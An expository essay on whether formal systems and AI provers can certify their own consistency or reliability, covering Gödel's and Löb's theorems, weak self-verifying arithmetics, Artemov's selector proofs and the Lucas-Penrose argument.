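# Can an AI system justifiably certify its own reliability?

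## What it would mean for a system to certify itself

A system certifies itself when it produces, by its own means, grounds for believing that it is consistent, sound or reliable. The question of whether such grounds can justify anyone's trust comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent system of axioms containing a modest amount of arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and logicians and philosophers have disputed how far that result applies ever since. The dispute now has a practical side because AI programs check their own work and may one day certify the programs that replace them.

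Theorem-proving programs are the simplest case. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI model on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them for errors in less than a day. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that the fault was a sign error. None of the three had come with code for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

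Suppose a reader wonders whether to trust one of the other 719. The model may output "yes" when asked, but the same machinery produced the sign error. A second program could check the first, but then the reader needs a reason to trust the second program. A proof that the model outputs only true theorems would settle the matter, provided the reader trusts the proof's axioms. Assessing these answers precisely requires some terms from logic.

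### Formal systems, proofs and Con(T)

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a computer can check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, a mechanical method must decide whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step uses a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of statements, each an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) credits this definition to David Hilbert and uses a single rule, which infers B from A and "if A then B".

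Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard formal system for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has symbols for zero, addition and multiplication, and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Two of its axioms govern addition: x + 0 = x, and x + Sy = S(x + y). With the usual rules for equality, they prove that 1 + 1 = 2 in three lines:

1. S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), from the axiom x + Sy = S(x + y)
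2. S0 + 0 = S0, from the axiom x + 0 = x
3. S0 + S0 = SS0, by putting line 2 into line 1

PA also has an induction axiom for every property its language can express: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a computer can easily check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A computer that can check proofs can also list theorems. It goes through all finite strings of symbols, shortest first, and prints the last line of every string that is a proof. But for a system as strong as PA, no program can decide in general whether a given sentence will appear on the list, and a sentence that is still missing after a very long search may still appear later.

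Gödel showed how to express statements about proofs in arithmetic. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so a fixed code can turn each of them into a number, much as a computer stores a text file. "The number p codes a proof of φ" is then a relation between numbers that PA can express and a computer can check. The provability predicate, written □, is defined using this relation, with □φ being the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ." For PA, for example, □(1 + 1 = 2) is true because the three-line proof above, written out in full, has a code number.

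A system T is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, including 0 = 1, so to show that T is consistent it is enough to show that T does not prove 0 = 1. The arithmetical sentence Con(T) states that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T, or in symbols ¬□(0 = 1).

Con(T) is what logicians call a Π1 sentence, which states that every whole number passes a test that a computer can run. "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is another example. Finding one number that fails the test refutes a Π1 sentence, but checking finitely many numbers that pass doesn't prove it. Years of using T without finding a contradiction are therefore evidence for Con(T), but not a proof.

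### A system that is consistent and still wrong

A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger than consistency. A sound system must be consistent, since 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent system can be unsound. The standard example is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA), which states that PA proves 0 = 1.

In a mailing-list reply, *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, Raatikainen (2006) gives the example of PA with ¬Con(PA) added as an axiom. If this enlarged system were inconsistent, PA alone would refute ¬Con(PA) and so prove Con(PA). By Gödel's theorem, PA cannot prove Con(PA) if PA is consistent. The enlarged system is then consistent too, yet it proves the false statement that PA is inconsistent.

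Yan Sheng, in a note on a mathematics blog, explains why such a falsehood never leads to a contradiction. The enlarged system proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It also proves, separately for each number anyone could name, that this number does not code one. Only all of these infinitely many theorems together would contradict the existence claim, and a proof can use only finitely many of them.

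Any proof in PA is also a proof in the enlarged system, so the enlarged system also proves the false statement that it is itself inconsistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including Con(T), the statement of its own consistency. As the textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* points out, a system's proof of its own consistency would therefore be no reason to think it consistent, even if Gödel's theorem did not rule one out.

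Consistency alone guarantees that a system containing PA proves no false Π1 sentence, that is, no false claim that every number passes some computable test. If the system proved such a claim, some number would fail the test, and the system could prove that failure by calculation, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent prover is therefore enough for a user who only wants theorems of the form "this program never outputs a negative number". The false theorem in the example has the form "there is a number such that", and consistency does not rule out false theorems of that form.

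Soundness is also harder to express than consistency. Con(PA) is a sentence in PA's own language, but Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth, so no single sentence in that language expresses the claim that everything PA proves is true.

### Programs as formal systems, and programs that make mistakes

These definitions concern axioms and rules, but an AI model contains no list of axioms. *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how the philosopher J. R. Lucas connected machines to formal systems in 1961. Lucas argued that a machine has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. Anyone with enough time and paper could write down a symbol for each, and the record of the machine's run would then be a formal proof.

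*Remarks on the Content and Extension of the Notion of Provability* (Horsten, 2005) uses Craig's lemma, a result from 1953, to link a machine to a formal system without examining the machine's inner workings. By the lemma, if a program can list a set of sentences, some formal system has exactly the same consequences as that set. For the program's nth output, φ, the system has the axiom "φ and φ and … and φ", with φ repeated n times. A computer can check whether a string is an axiom by counting the repetitions, running the program up to its nth output and comparing that output with the repeated sentence. The construction doesn't depend on how the program produces its outputs, so it also applies to a neural network with fixed weights and a fixed source of random numbers.

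The translation causes trouble for neural networks because they are sometimes wrong. The formal system contains the program's outputs and everything that follows from them, which is harmless while the outputs are all true. But as soon as one output contradicts another, the system is inconsistent and every sentence is a theorem. It is then neither consistent nor sound, whether the model makes one mistake in a million proofs or simply guesses. Lucas faced the same difficulty with human beings, who also contradict themselves. He replied that their inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies", and that people withdraw them on noticing them, as OpenAI did with its three manuscripts. That is a reasonable description of people, but a formal system has no way to withdraw a theorem.

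One way to recover a formal system is to count as theorems only what a proof checker accepts. The network then only proposes proofs, and the checker supplies the axioms and rules. AI systems now produce proofs at a scale that leaves people little choice but to rely on a checker. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came to 13 million lines of Lean, generated in 11 days. But a checker verifies only the proof of the formal statement it receives. By Xena's count, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. A checker also does not verify anything the network does besides proving theorems.

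Reliability is a weaker alternative to soundness. It means being right, or behaving as required, in a stated share of a stated range of cases. Because it tolerates errors and applies to conduct as well as to theorems, it is the natural standard for most AI systems. A claim of reliability must specify both the share and the range. Three known errors in 722 manuscripts do not establish a reliability of 99.6 per cent, because many of the others had still not been carefully checked a month later. A figure measured on one range of problems may also not hold on another.

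### Who certifies, and on what support

The prover might do the certifying itself, or a human or machine overseer might do it from outside. A predecessor might also certify its successor, either a later version of itself or a new agent that it builds to act in its place.

When a system checks itself, the fault that spoils its work may also spoil the check. An overseer avoids that problem but has to trust its own instruments. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman makes this point about Lean in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes claims that Lean has verified, but he regards this as basically an appeal to authority and does not count the results as known until he has studied them and convinced himself. A predecessor, like an overseer, is separate from the system it certifies. But if its successor reasons from the same axioms, certifying the successor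 is close to certifying itself, and Gödel's limits apply again.

The most demanding kind of support for a certificate is a proof from the system's own axioms. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof of consistency, and a later theorem by Martin Löb rules out such a proof of the general claim that whatever the system proves is true.

A system's consistency can often be proved from stronger axioms. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of arithmetic in 1936 using an assumption that is not available in PA. But as Lucas himself conceded, such proofs are weak because the wider assumptions must also be consistent. *The Unprovability of Consistency* asks readers to explain why a proof in a system stronger than ZFC, the axioms of set theory that suffice for nearly all of mathematics, would hardly reassure somebody who doubts ZFC. The stronger system contains the doubted axioms and adds more, so it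 is at least as doubtful.

Using a weaker system does not help either. If ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, no part of ZFC can prove that ZFC is consistent. This defeated Hilbert's hope of proving all of mathematics consistent from a small, uncontroversial base. For the same reason, an overseer whose axioms are only part of an AI prover's cannot prove that the prover is consistent.

The remaining grade is evidence, which includes test results, a long record without contradictions, and inspection of the code. Evidence comes in degrees, and a new observation can overturn it. In a passage that Aldini quotes in conference slides, Gödel allowed that a theorem-proving machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, although nobody could prove that it yields only correct theorems. In that case, evidence would be all that anyone had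 for the machine's correctness.

Saying that a system certified itself is incomplete without specifying which property it certified and what kind of support it gave. A model that scores its own answers on a thousand test questions provides evidence of its reliability, and no theorem of logic rules this out. The doubts about such a score are practical, such as whether the questions are representative and whether the scoring shares the model's blind spots. Gödel's theorem applies to a different claim, that a system can prove its consistency from its own axioms.

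### Why a dispute about human minds matters here

Much of the careful work on these limits comes from an argument over whether people are machines. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose held that people can see that their own reasoning is sound and that no machine can do this, so the mind is not a machine. To answer them, critics had to work out what any reasoner can know about itself, including whether it can establish its own consistency and whether it can find out which program it is running. The difficulty, as Horsten points out, is that whatever a person proves must be true, by the meaning of "prove", yet nobody can be certain that everything he takes for an axiom is true. These questions are about programs and proofs, and the answers depend little on whether the reasoner has a brain.

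In June 1972, at a meeting devoted to John von Neumann, Gödel asked whether there is "anything paradoxical in the idea of a machine that knows its own program completely". The logician Hao Wang reported the question, and Horsten puts it at the head of his paper. In *A machine that knows its own code*, Alexander (2013) later constructed such a machine in a precise formal sense. The trade-off is that the machine does not know that what it knows is true.

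## Why a system cannot prove that whatever it proves is true

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that formal systems have a limit similar to the one on Alexander's machine. A reflection principle for a system T states, for each sentence φ, that if T proves φ then φ is true, or in symbols □φ → φ. Anyone who trusts T accepts all of these statements. By Löb's theorem, T proves □φ → φ only when it also proves φ. Gödel's theorem about consistency follows from Löb's in one step.

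### What a system can prove about its own proofs

Both theorems depend on three facts about the provability predicate □, which logicians call the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays stated conditions of this kind in a 1939 textbook, and Löb later simplified them. For a system T that contains PA, *The Unprovability of Consistency* gives them as follows:

1. If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
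2. T proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
3. T proves □φ → □□φ.

The first condition means that whenever T proves a sentence φ, T also proves that φ is provable. It holds because the proof has a code number, and PA can confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. The second condition means that T proves that if "if φ then χ" and φ are both provable, then χ is provable too. It holds because one can write the proof of φ after the proof of "if φ then χ" and add χ as a last line. The third condition means that the first is itself a theorem of T, so T proves that if φ is provable, then it is provable that φ is provable. Establishing this takes about a dozen pages, because PA has to prove in general what the first condition covers case by case.

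None of these conditions lets T infer φ from □φ. □φ means only that some number codes a proof of φ. It doesn't supply the number, so T has no proof to decode. T can make the inference when the number is specified. According to Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, Gödel suggested in 1938 that PA proves "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ" for each specific n. If n codes such a proof, PA proves φ; otherwise, PA can confirm by calculation that the "if" clause is false.

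### Löb's theorem and Gödel's theorem

Löb's proof needs a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In effect, ψ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then φ". Let diag be the operation that takes the code number of a formula with a blank, writes that number in the blank, and returns the code number of the resulting sentence. Let k be the code number of the formula "if the sentence with code number diag(x) is provable, then φ", where x is the blank. Writing k for x produces ψ. Since diag(k) is the code number of ψ, T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ.

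Suppose that T proves □φ → φ for some sentence φ. Then T proves every line below:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the construction of ψ
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 1 by the first condition
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 2 by two uses of the second condition
4. □ψ → □□ψ, by the third condition
5. □ψ → □φ, from lines 3 and 4
6. □φ → φ, by supposition
7. □ψ → φ, from lines 5 and 6
8. ψ, from lines 1 and 7
9. □ψ, from line 8 by the first condition
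10. φ, from lines 7 and 9

So T proves φ. The reasoning resembles an old paradox about the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", which seems to prove that he does. Löb replaced "true" with "provable". The step from a sentence's truth to the sentence itself is automatic in the paradox, but Löb's proof has to assume the corresponding step from provability to the sentence itself, at line 6, and it yields a theorem instead of a contradiction.

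For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. PA proves "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself. The conditional is then useless, because the conjecture already has a proof. A reflection principle would be useful for sentences whose proofs nobody has yet seen, but PA cannot prove it in those cases.

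To obtain Gödel's theorem, let φ be 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the statement □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T proves Con(T), then by Löb's theorem T proves 0 = 1. Therefore, if T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T).

### The same argument for a reasoner that need not be a machine

The derivation relies only on the three conditions for □, so it applies to any predicate that satisfies them. *The Unprovability of Consistency* includes an exercise with the predicate "is the code of a sentence", which satisfies all three but has nothing to do with proof. The symbol □ could also stand for belief.

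Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, published a version of this kind, which Daryl McCullough had suggested to him, as a reply to the second of two arguments by Penrose. Let B(A) mean that a certain reasoner believes A. The reasoner can do ordinary arithmetic, and there are some things that she can assert "unassailably", with no room for doubt. Chalmers makes four assumptions:

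1. If she can assert A, then she can assert B(A).
2. She can assert that if B(A) and B(A → C), then B(C).
3. She can assert that if B(A), then B(B(A)).
4. She can assert ¬B(false), meaning that she does not believe a contradiction.

Using diag again, she constructs a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G". Slightly shortened, the derivation continues with things that she can assert:

5. G ↔ ¬B(G), by the construction of G
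6. B(G) → B(¬B(G)), from 5 by assumptions 1 and 2
7. B(G) → B(B(G)), by assumption 3
8. B(G) → B(false), from 6 and 7 by assumption 2
9. ¬B(G), from 8 and assumption 4
10. G, from 5 and 9
11. B(G), from 10 by assumption 1
12. B(false), from 8 and 11

Line 12 contradicts assumption 4. The argument does not assume that a program generates her assertions, that her beliefs derive from a list of axioms, or that she is made of any particular material. If human mathematicians meet the four assumptions, the same contradiction follows for them as for a computer. Chalmers attributes the contradiction to assumption 4: "Perhaps we are sound, but we cannot know unassailably that we are sound."

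Someone could instead reject one of the other assumptions, such as assumption 2, which is an idealization because real people do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs. But arguments that no machine can match human reasoning usually idealize people in the same way, and Chalmers points out that Penrose relied on such assumptions throughout.

The argument also depends on the word "unassailably". If "believes" only meant "considers at least 95 per cent likely", a person could consider A and "if A then C" each 95 per cent likely but C only 90 per cent likely. Assumption 2 would then fail, and the derivation would stop at line 6. The argument therefore allows a person to be fairly confident of her own consistency, but not to have the kind of certainty that a proof is supposed to give.

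### What a proof of one's own consistency would be worth

Even if Gödel's theorem allowed a system to prove its own consistency, the proof would reassure nobody, since an inconsistent system can also prove itself consistent. In *The Consistency of Arithmetic*, Chow (2018) writes that doubts about a system "would hardly be allayed just because it vouched for itself". He adds that every proof has to start from something unproved, which was obvious before Gödel.

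Michael Resnik argued in 1974 that a consistency proof from outside a system S does not help either in the case that matters most, where S is already as strong as any system we are willing to take seriously. Such a proof normally uses methods that S lacks. Resnik concluded that it "will yield no epistemological gain" in this case, since we have no reason to accept the extra methods. Evert Beth and Paul Cohen had made the broader claim that a consistency proof must always use methods less elementary or more powerful than those of the system.

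Detlefsen (1979), in *On Interpreting Gödel's Second Theorem*, rejects both views. Gödel's theorem shows that the premises of a consistency proof for S lie outside S, but not that they are more doubtful than S. Con(S) lies outside S, yet anyone who believes the axioms of S has to believe Con(S), so S with Con(S) added seems no more doubtful than S alone. If we take S seriously, we should also take this stronger system seriously, so S is not the strongest system we take seriously. Detlefsen concludes that Resnik's claim may not apply to any system.

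Detlefsen argues against Beth and Cohen from the fact that PA proves the consistency of every finite part of itself. People accept most of PA's infinitely many induction axioms only because they fit a general pattern. Anyone who doubts the pattern should equally doubt any single axiom accepted because of it, so some finite part of PA is already as doubtful as the whole. That part's consistency is then as doubtful as PA's, yet finitely many axioms of PA prove it. Detlefsen infers that PA's consistency is no more doubtful than premises PA already uses.

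These arguments show that Gödel's theorem does not make every consistency proof worthless, but they do not provide a proof that would reassure someone who doubts that S is consistent. Detlefsen grants that deriving Con(S) from the premise Con(S) is trivial, because anyone who doubts the conclusion also doubts the premise. A reassuring proof would need a premise outside S that the doubter could come to accept for independent reasons.

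Gentzen's 1936 proof of the consistency of PA is the best-known attempt. Chow explains that its assumptions are neither weaker nor stronger than PA. They are a very modest theory of computation, without most of PA's induction axioms, and one additional principle. The principle is about finite lists whose items are themselves such lists, ordered much like words in a dictionary. It holds that a sequence of these lists that never goes up must eventually stop changing. Gentzen's method would turn any PA proof of 0 = 1 into a sequence that goes down forever.

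A mathematician who doubts PA's induction axioms but accepts the principle about lists learns something from this proof. Other mathematicians remain unconvinced. In a 2010 lecture, Fields Medalist Vladimir Voevodsky discussed two of the standard consistency proofs for PA and said that neither convinced him.

### Systems that give up some arithmetic

Gödel's theorem applies only to systems with enough arithmetic, and the logician Dan Willard spent decades looking for systems just below that threshold. The direct way to have a system assert its own consistency is to add an axiom stating "there is no proof of 0 = 1 from the other axioms together with this one". Any system can have such an axiom, but it makes most systems inconsistent, because 0 = 1 then follows from the axiom by Gödel's argument.

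*A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) describes systems that remain consistent when the axiom is added. These systems treat addition and multiplication as relations between three numbers, such as "x, y and z satisfy x + y = z", and do not always assume that such a z exists. This weakness interferes with the second derivability condition. Under the usual coding, two proofs written one after the other have a code number roughly as large as the product of their codes. A system that cannot prove that every pair of numbers has a product therefore cannot prove in the usual way that the combined proof has a code.

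How much a system must give up depends on the kind of deduction whose consistency it proves:

| What the system assumes | What is known about proving its own consistency |
|---|---|
| It does not assume that every number has a next number | Some systems prove it for ordinary deduction |
| Every number has a next number | No natural system proves it for ordinary deduction |
| Every two numbers also have a sum | Some systems prove it for semantic tableaux, a restricted method of deduction |
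| Every two numbers also have a product | No natural system proves it even for semantic tableaux |

Semantic tableaux do not allow inferring C from A and "if A then C", so a user of a system based on them cannot prove a result once and then build on it, as mathematicians normally do. Many of Willard's systems do prove PA's Π1 theorems, rewritten in terms of the three-number relations, so they are not weak in every respect.

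Even so, these systems include their own consistency as an axiom, which is not evidence that they are consistent. Willard had to use ordinary mathematics, outside the systems, to prove that adding the axiom was safe. He describes such a system as having "an almost instinctive form of faith in its own internal consistency".

*A weak set theory that proves its own consistency* (Pakhomov, 2019) gives a more natural example, in which consistency is a theorem and no axiom refers to itself. The theory has a separate axiom for each whole number, stating that the number exists, but it does not prove that every number has a next one, so it cannot rule out a largest number. Any given proof uses only finitely many of the axioms, and those axioms are all true of some finite collection of objects. A contradiction cannot be true of any collection, so no proof can end in one. Pakhomov shows that a version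 of this argument can be given within the theory itself.

### Changing the wording of Con

Other exceptions keep all of PA and change the sentence that expresses consistency. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a deliberately silly example. Call a sentence provable* if it is provable and is not the sentence 0 = 1. PA easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. But this predicate violates the second derivability condition, because in an inconsistent system φ and φ → (0 = 1) could both be provable* while 0 = 1 is not.

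Solomon Feferman published a much subtler example in 1960. Con(PA) has to include a description of PA's axioms, and Feferman used an unusual one: a standard axiom counts only if it and the axioms before it in the standard list are jointly consistent. If PA is consistent, this description picks out exactly the usual axioms. PA proves the resulting consistency statement because the description leaves out any axiom that would cause a contradiction. But PA cannot prove that this description and the usual one pick out the same axioms. As Pakhomov notes, the description also lacks the simple logical form that would let a computer search confirm, in general, that a sentence meets it.

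Another variant uses J. B. Rosser's definition of proof. A Rosser proof of a sentence is an ordinary proof for which no proof with a smaller code number proves the sentence's negation. Many systems prove that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof. Heck (2019), in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, points out that a very weak arithmetic proves this even about many inconsistent systems. An inconsistent system only needs its first proof of 0 ≠ 1 to come before its first proof of 0 = 1. Proving that 0 = 1 has no Rosser proof in a system therefore does not establish that the system is consistent.

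### No contradiction in short proofs

PA does prove its own consistency for proofs of limited length. Let Con(PA, n) be the statement that no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it can prove Con(PA, n) for any given n by checking the finitely many strings of at most n symbols. But if proofs are written in 0s and 1s, this check already covers more than 10^300 strings when n = 1,000.

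In 1979 Harvey Friedman asked whether much shorter proofs exist. They do, according to Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016). PA has a proof of Con(PA, n) whose length is at most polynomial in n, meaning at most a constant times a fixed power of n. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) adds that a program can write these proofs in polynomial time, and that a very weak theory of arithmetic proves that the program works. Friedman had shown that the proofs cannot be arbitrarily short, and a later result put the minimum length, for one common style of proof, at roughly n/(log n)².

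The short proofs are less reassuring than they may appear. If PA had a contradiction of fewer than n symbols, it would still prove Con(PA, n), because a system with a contradiction proves everything. A reader who doubts PA should prefer the exhaustive search, which relies only on elementary calculation, but that search is far too long to carry out. Ideally, a weaker system that the doubter accepts would have short proofs of Con(PA, n). Pudlák considers it very plausible that no sufficiently weaker system does. A proof of this would also prove P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory, so he expects it to be extremely difficult to find.

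The same difficulty arises when PA is used to check a stronger system. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) describes Pudlák's conjecture that a system T has no polynomial-length proofs of the bounded consistency of T + Con(T). The known proofs of this bounded consistency formalize a brute-force search and are exponentially long.

### Consistency one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, argues that Gödel's theorem does not concern consistency in the original sense. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025), he reads the statement "Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent" as an infinite series of claims: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, and so on.

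Artemov objects to the phrase "every number" in the single sentence Con(PA). PA's axioms are true of the ordinary whole numbers, but also of larger structures that contain objects beyond all the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures Con(PA) is false, because one of the extra objects passes the test for coding a proof of 0 = 1. Such an object doesn't correspond to any finite list of sentences, so Artemov thinks it should not count against PA's consistency.

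PA proves each claim in the series by calculation, but an infinite collection of proofs is not itself a proof. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) therefore requires two finite things: a program, called a selector, that takes n and returns a PA proof of the nth claim, and a single PA proof that the program always succeeds.

Tarski's theorem rules out a formula of PA that defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for any fixed level of complexity, PA has a formula that defines truth for sentences up to that level. Artemov's selector uses these formulas. Given a purported proof d, it finds the most complex sentence in d and chooses a truth formula that covers it. It then writes out an argument that the axioms in d are true in this limited sense, that the rules preserve this kind of truth, and that 0 = 1 is not true, so d does not end in 0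 = 1. Because there is no limit on the complexity of d, no single truth formula covers every case, and PA cannot combine the cases into a proof of Con(PA).

Grobner extends the method to ZF, the usual axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. His selector lists the finitely many axioms that d uses and invokes a ZF proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner regards this as compatible with Gödel's theorem. A program can produce a proof for each case, but the system still cannot prove the single sentence that covers every case.

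Most of the debate is about whether this counts as a proof of consistency. PA proves that, for every n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. Concluding that no n codes such a proof requires inferring that these statements are true because PA proves them. That inference relies on a reflection principle, and Löb's theorem prevents PA from proving the general principle needed here. The point about additional objects also applies to every general theorem of PA, including those about primes, and mathematicians do not usually restate those theorems as infinite series of statements.

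When Artemov circulated an early version in 2019, several logicians replied on the same mailing list. Chow considered results of this kind long known and saw no new philosophical insight in them (*Forward: Provability of Consistency*, 2019). Chow also objected to the principle that a series is provable by elementary means if each of its members is (*Provability of Consistency*, 2019). If Goldbach's conjecture is true, it can be checked for each even number by calculation, so under this principle a proof of the conjecture by any means would make it provable by elementary means. Requiring PA to prove that the selector works answers this objection. Artemov points out that PA cannot prove this for the consistency of PA with Con(PA) added, although every claim in that series is true if the enlarged system is consistent.

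Heck raised a more serious difficulty. A weak part of PA proves, for every system T containing basic arithmetic, that T proves each claim in T's consistency series. If T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including these claims. If T is consistent, each claim is true and T can confirm it by calculation. The argument applies even to PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. Artemov (2019), replying in the same thread, called this a misunderstanding and said his real proposal was different. Heck answered that Artemov's proof was an informal version of the same result.

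*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) states that a system T has a selector proof of the consistency of a system W exactly when T proves that if T is consistent, then so is W (Con(T) → Con(W)). Gadsby credits this result to Aleksandar Ignjatović. When W is T itself, the condition becomes Con(T) → Con(T), which every system proves. Gadsby does not take sides on whether selector proofs establish consistency, but he finds them useful for other purposes. For example, PA has a selector proof that every Goodstein sequence reaches zero, a truth about whole numbers that PA cannot prove in the ordinary way.

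In his 2026 paper, Artemov accepts that some selectors are worthless. One checks whether d is a proof of 0 = 1 and, if it is, uses the contradiction to prove that d is not such a proof. He excludes such selectors by requiring an informal mathematical argument that convinces the reader. He uses the formal version in PA only to show that the argument relies on nothing beyond PA's axioms. He adds that defenders of Con(PA) also need an informal judgment, since they must reject Rosser's version as contrived.

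This is a fair answer to the objection that the proof is trivial, but it relies on the informal argument, which persuades only people who already believe that PA's axioms are true. If PA were inconsistent and d were a proof of 0 = 1, Artemov's selector and Grobner's would both still return a formal proof that d does not prove 0 = 1, even though a reader could see that it does by looking at its last line.

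Artemov also claims that his result removes a logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. The barrier concerns only proofs that do not exist yet, since for a proof that already exists, PA can always prove "if this number codes a proof of φ, then φ". An agent deciding now whether to act on whatever it or its successor will later prove needs □φ → φ in advance, and a selector does not provide that.

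## The claim that people can certify themselves and machines cannot

Every machine's mathematical output amounts to the theorems of some formal system, so Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what a machine can prove about itself. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that people do not have the same limits. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) held that it is "both proper and reasonable for a mind to assert its own consistency". If he was right, mathematicians can vouch for their own reasoning in a way that no AI system could. According to Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel’s Theorem*, most logicians reject the argument, but they disagree about where it goes wrong.

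### Lucas's argument

Lucas relies on the sentence that Gödel used to prove his first incompleteness theorem. For a formal system S that contains PA, the Gödel sentence G(S) is an arithmetical sentence that PA proves equivalent to "S does not prove G(S)". If S proved G(S), it would also prove that G(S) is provable, by the first derivability condition, and so contradict itself. A consistent S therefore does not prove G(S), which makes G(S) true. The argument then runs as follows:

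1. A machine has a fixed set of instructions, so the sentences that it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system S.
2. A machine that matched a human mind would be able to do arithmetic, so S contains basic arithmetic.
3. If S is consistent, it does not prove G(S), so the machine cannot produce G(S) as true.
4. Lucas can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G(S) is true.
5. Lucas can therefore do something that the machine cannot do, so he is not that machine.
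6. The same reasoning works for any other machine, so he is not a machine at all.

Lucas compared the argument to a game. A mechanist, someone who believes that minds are machines, moves first by specifying a machine, and Lucas replies with its Gödel sentence. The mechanist can add that sentence to the machine as an axiom, but the result is a different machine with a different Gödel sentence. Adding a rule that generates an endless series of Gödel sentences doesn't help either, because the machine with the rule has a Gödel sentence of its own.

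Alan Turing had pointed out in 1950 that such a victory is over only one machine, and that nobody could defeat all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to, because if he is a machine, he must be a particular one, so he only has to show that he differs from each machine anyone specifies.

### Penrose's versions

Penrose gave essentially the same argument in his book *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). In a 1996 talk, *The Gödelian Argument* (2003), Lucas explains that Penrose's version differs from his own by relying on a related theorem of Turing's and by considering the output of all the world's mathematicians together, rather than one fairly numerate person.

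A more careful version appears in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It starts from a numbered list of all computer programs that take a whole number as input. Let C_q(n) be the run of program q on input n. Suppose mathematicians have a procedure A for establishing that certain runs never halt: given q and n, A halts only if C_q(n) runs forever. A need not recognize every such run, but it makes no mistakes. The argument has four steps:

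1. When A works on a pair of equal numbers (n, n), its behaviour depends on n alone. Some program on the list, say program k, therefore behaves in the same way on input n.
2. Putting k for n, A halts on (k, k) exactly when C_k(k) halts.
3. If A halted on (k, k), then C_k(k) would run forever, because A makes no mistakes. By step 2 it would also halt, which is impossible.
4. A therefore does not halt on (k, k). By step 2, C_k(k) runs forever, and A never establishes this.

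Anyone who knows that A is sound, meaning that it makes no mistakes, can follow these steps and conclude that C_k(k) runs forever. Mathematicians who knew that A was sound would then know something that A could not establish, so A could not be their whole method. Penrose concludes that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm".

Chalmers accepts this conclusion, but it is weaker than the claim that mathematicians use no algorithm. They may be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound. Penrose has to rule this out to support his larger claim that computation cannot explain human thought.

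### Machines can prove the conditional too

Hilary Putnam objected to step 4 of Lucas's argument in 1960, and Raatikainen calls this the standard objection in *Remarks on the Gödelian Anti-Mechanist Arguments*. Gödel's proof shows only that if S is consistent, then G(S) is true, and S proves this conditional too. Feferman points out in *Penrose’s Gödelian argument* (1995) that PA proves the stronger result that Con(S) and G(S) are equivalent. To assert G(S) outright, Lucas has to know that S is consistent.

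This may seem a small demand for PA, since most mathematicians understand and believe its axioms. Raatikainen thinks textbooks mislead readers by starting from such familiar systems. People are less confident that set theory is consistent than that PA is, and less confident still when set theory is given extra axioms about very large infinities. For an unfamiliar system, they may have no useful intuition. Krajewski's example is New Foundations, W. V. Quine's set theory, whose consistency was still an open question when Krajewski wrote. Understanding Gödel's theorem had not helped anyone settle it.

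Lucas answers that the mechanist must vouch for the machine's consistency. If the mechanist cannot, the machine fails, because an inconsistent machine would assert anything and would be a poor model of a mind. If the mechanist does, Lucas concludes that G(S) is true, and the machine fails because it cannot produce G(S).

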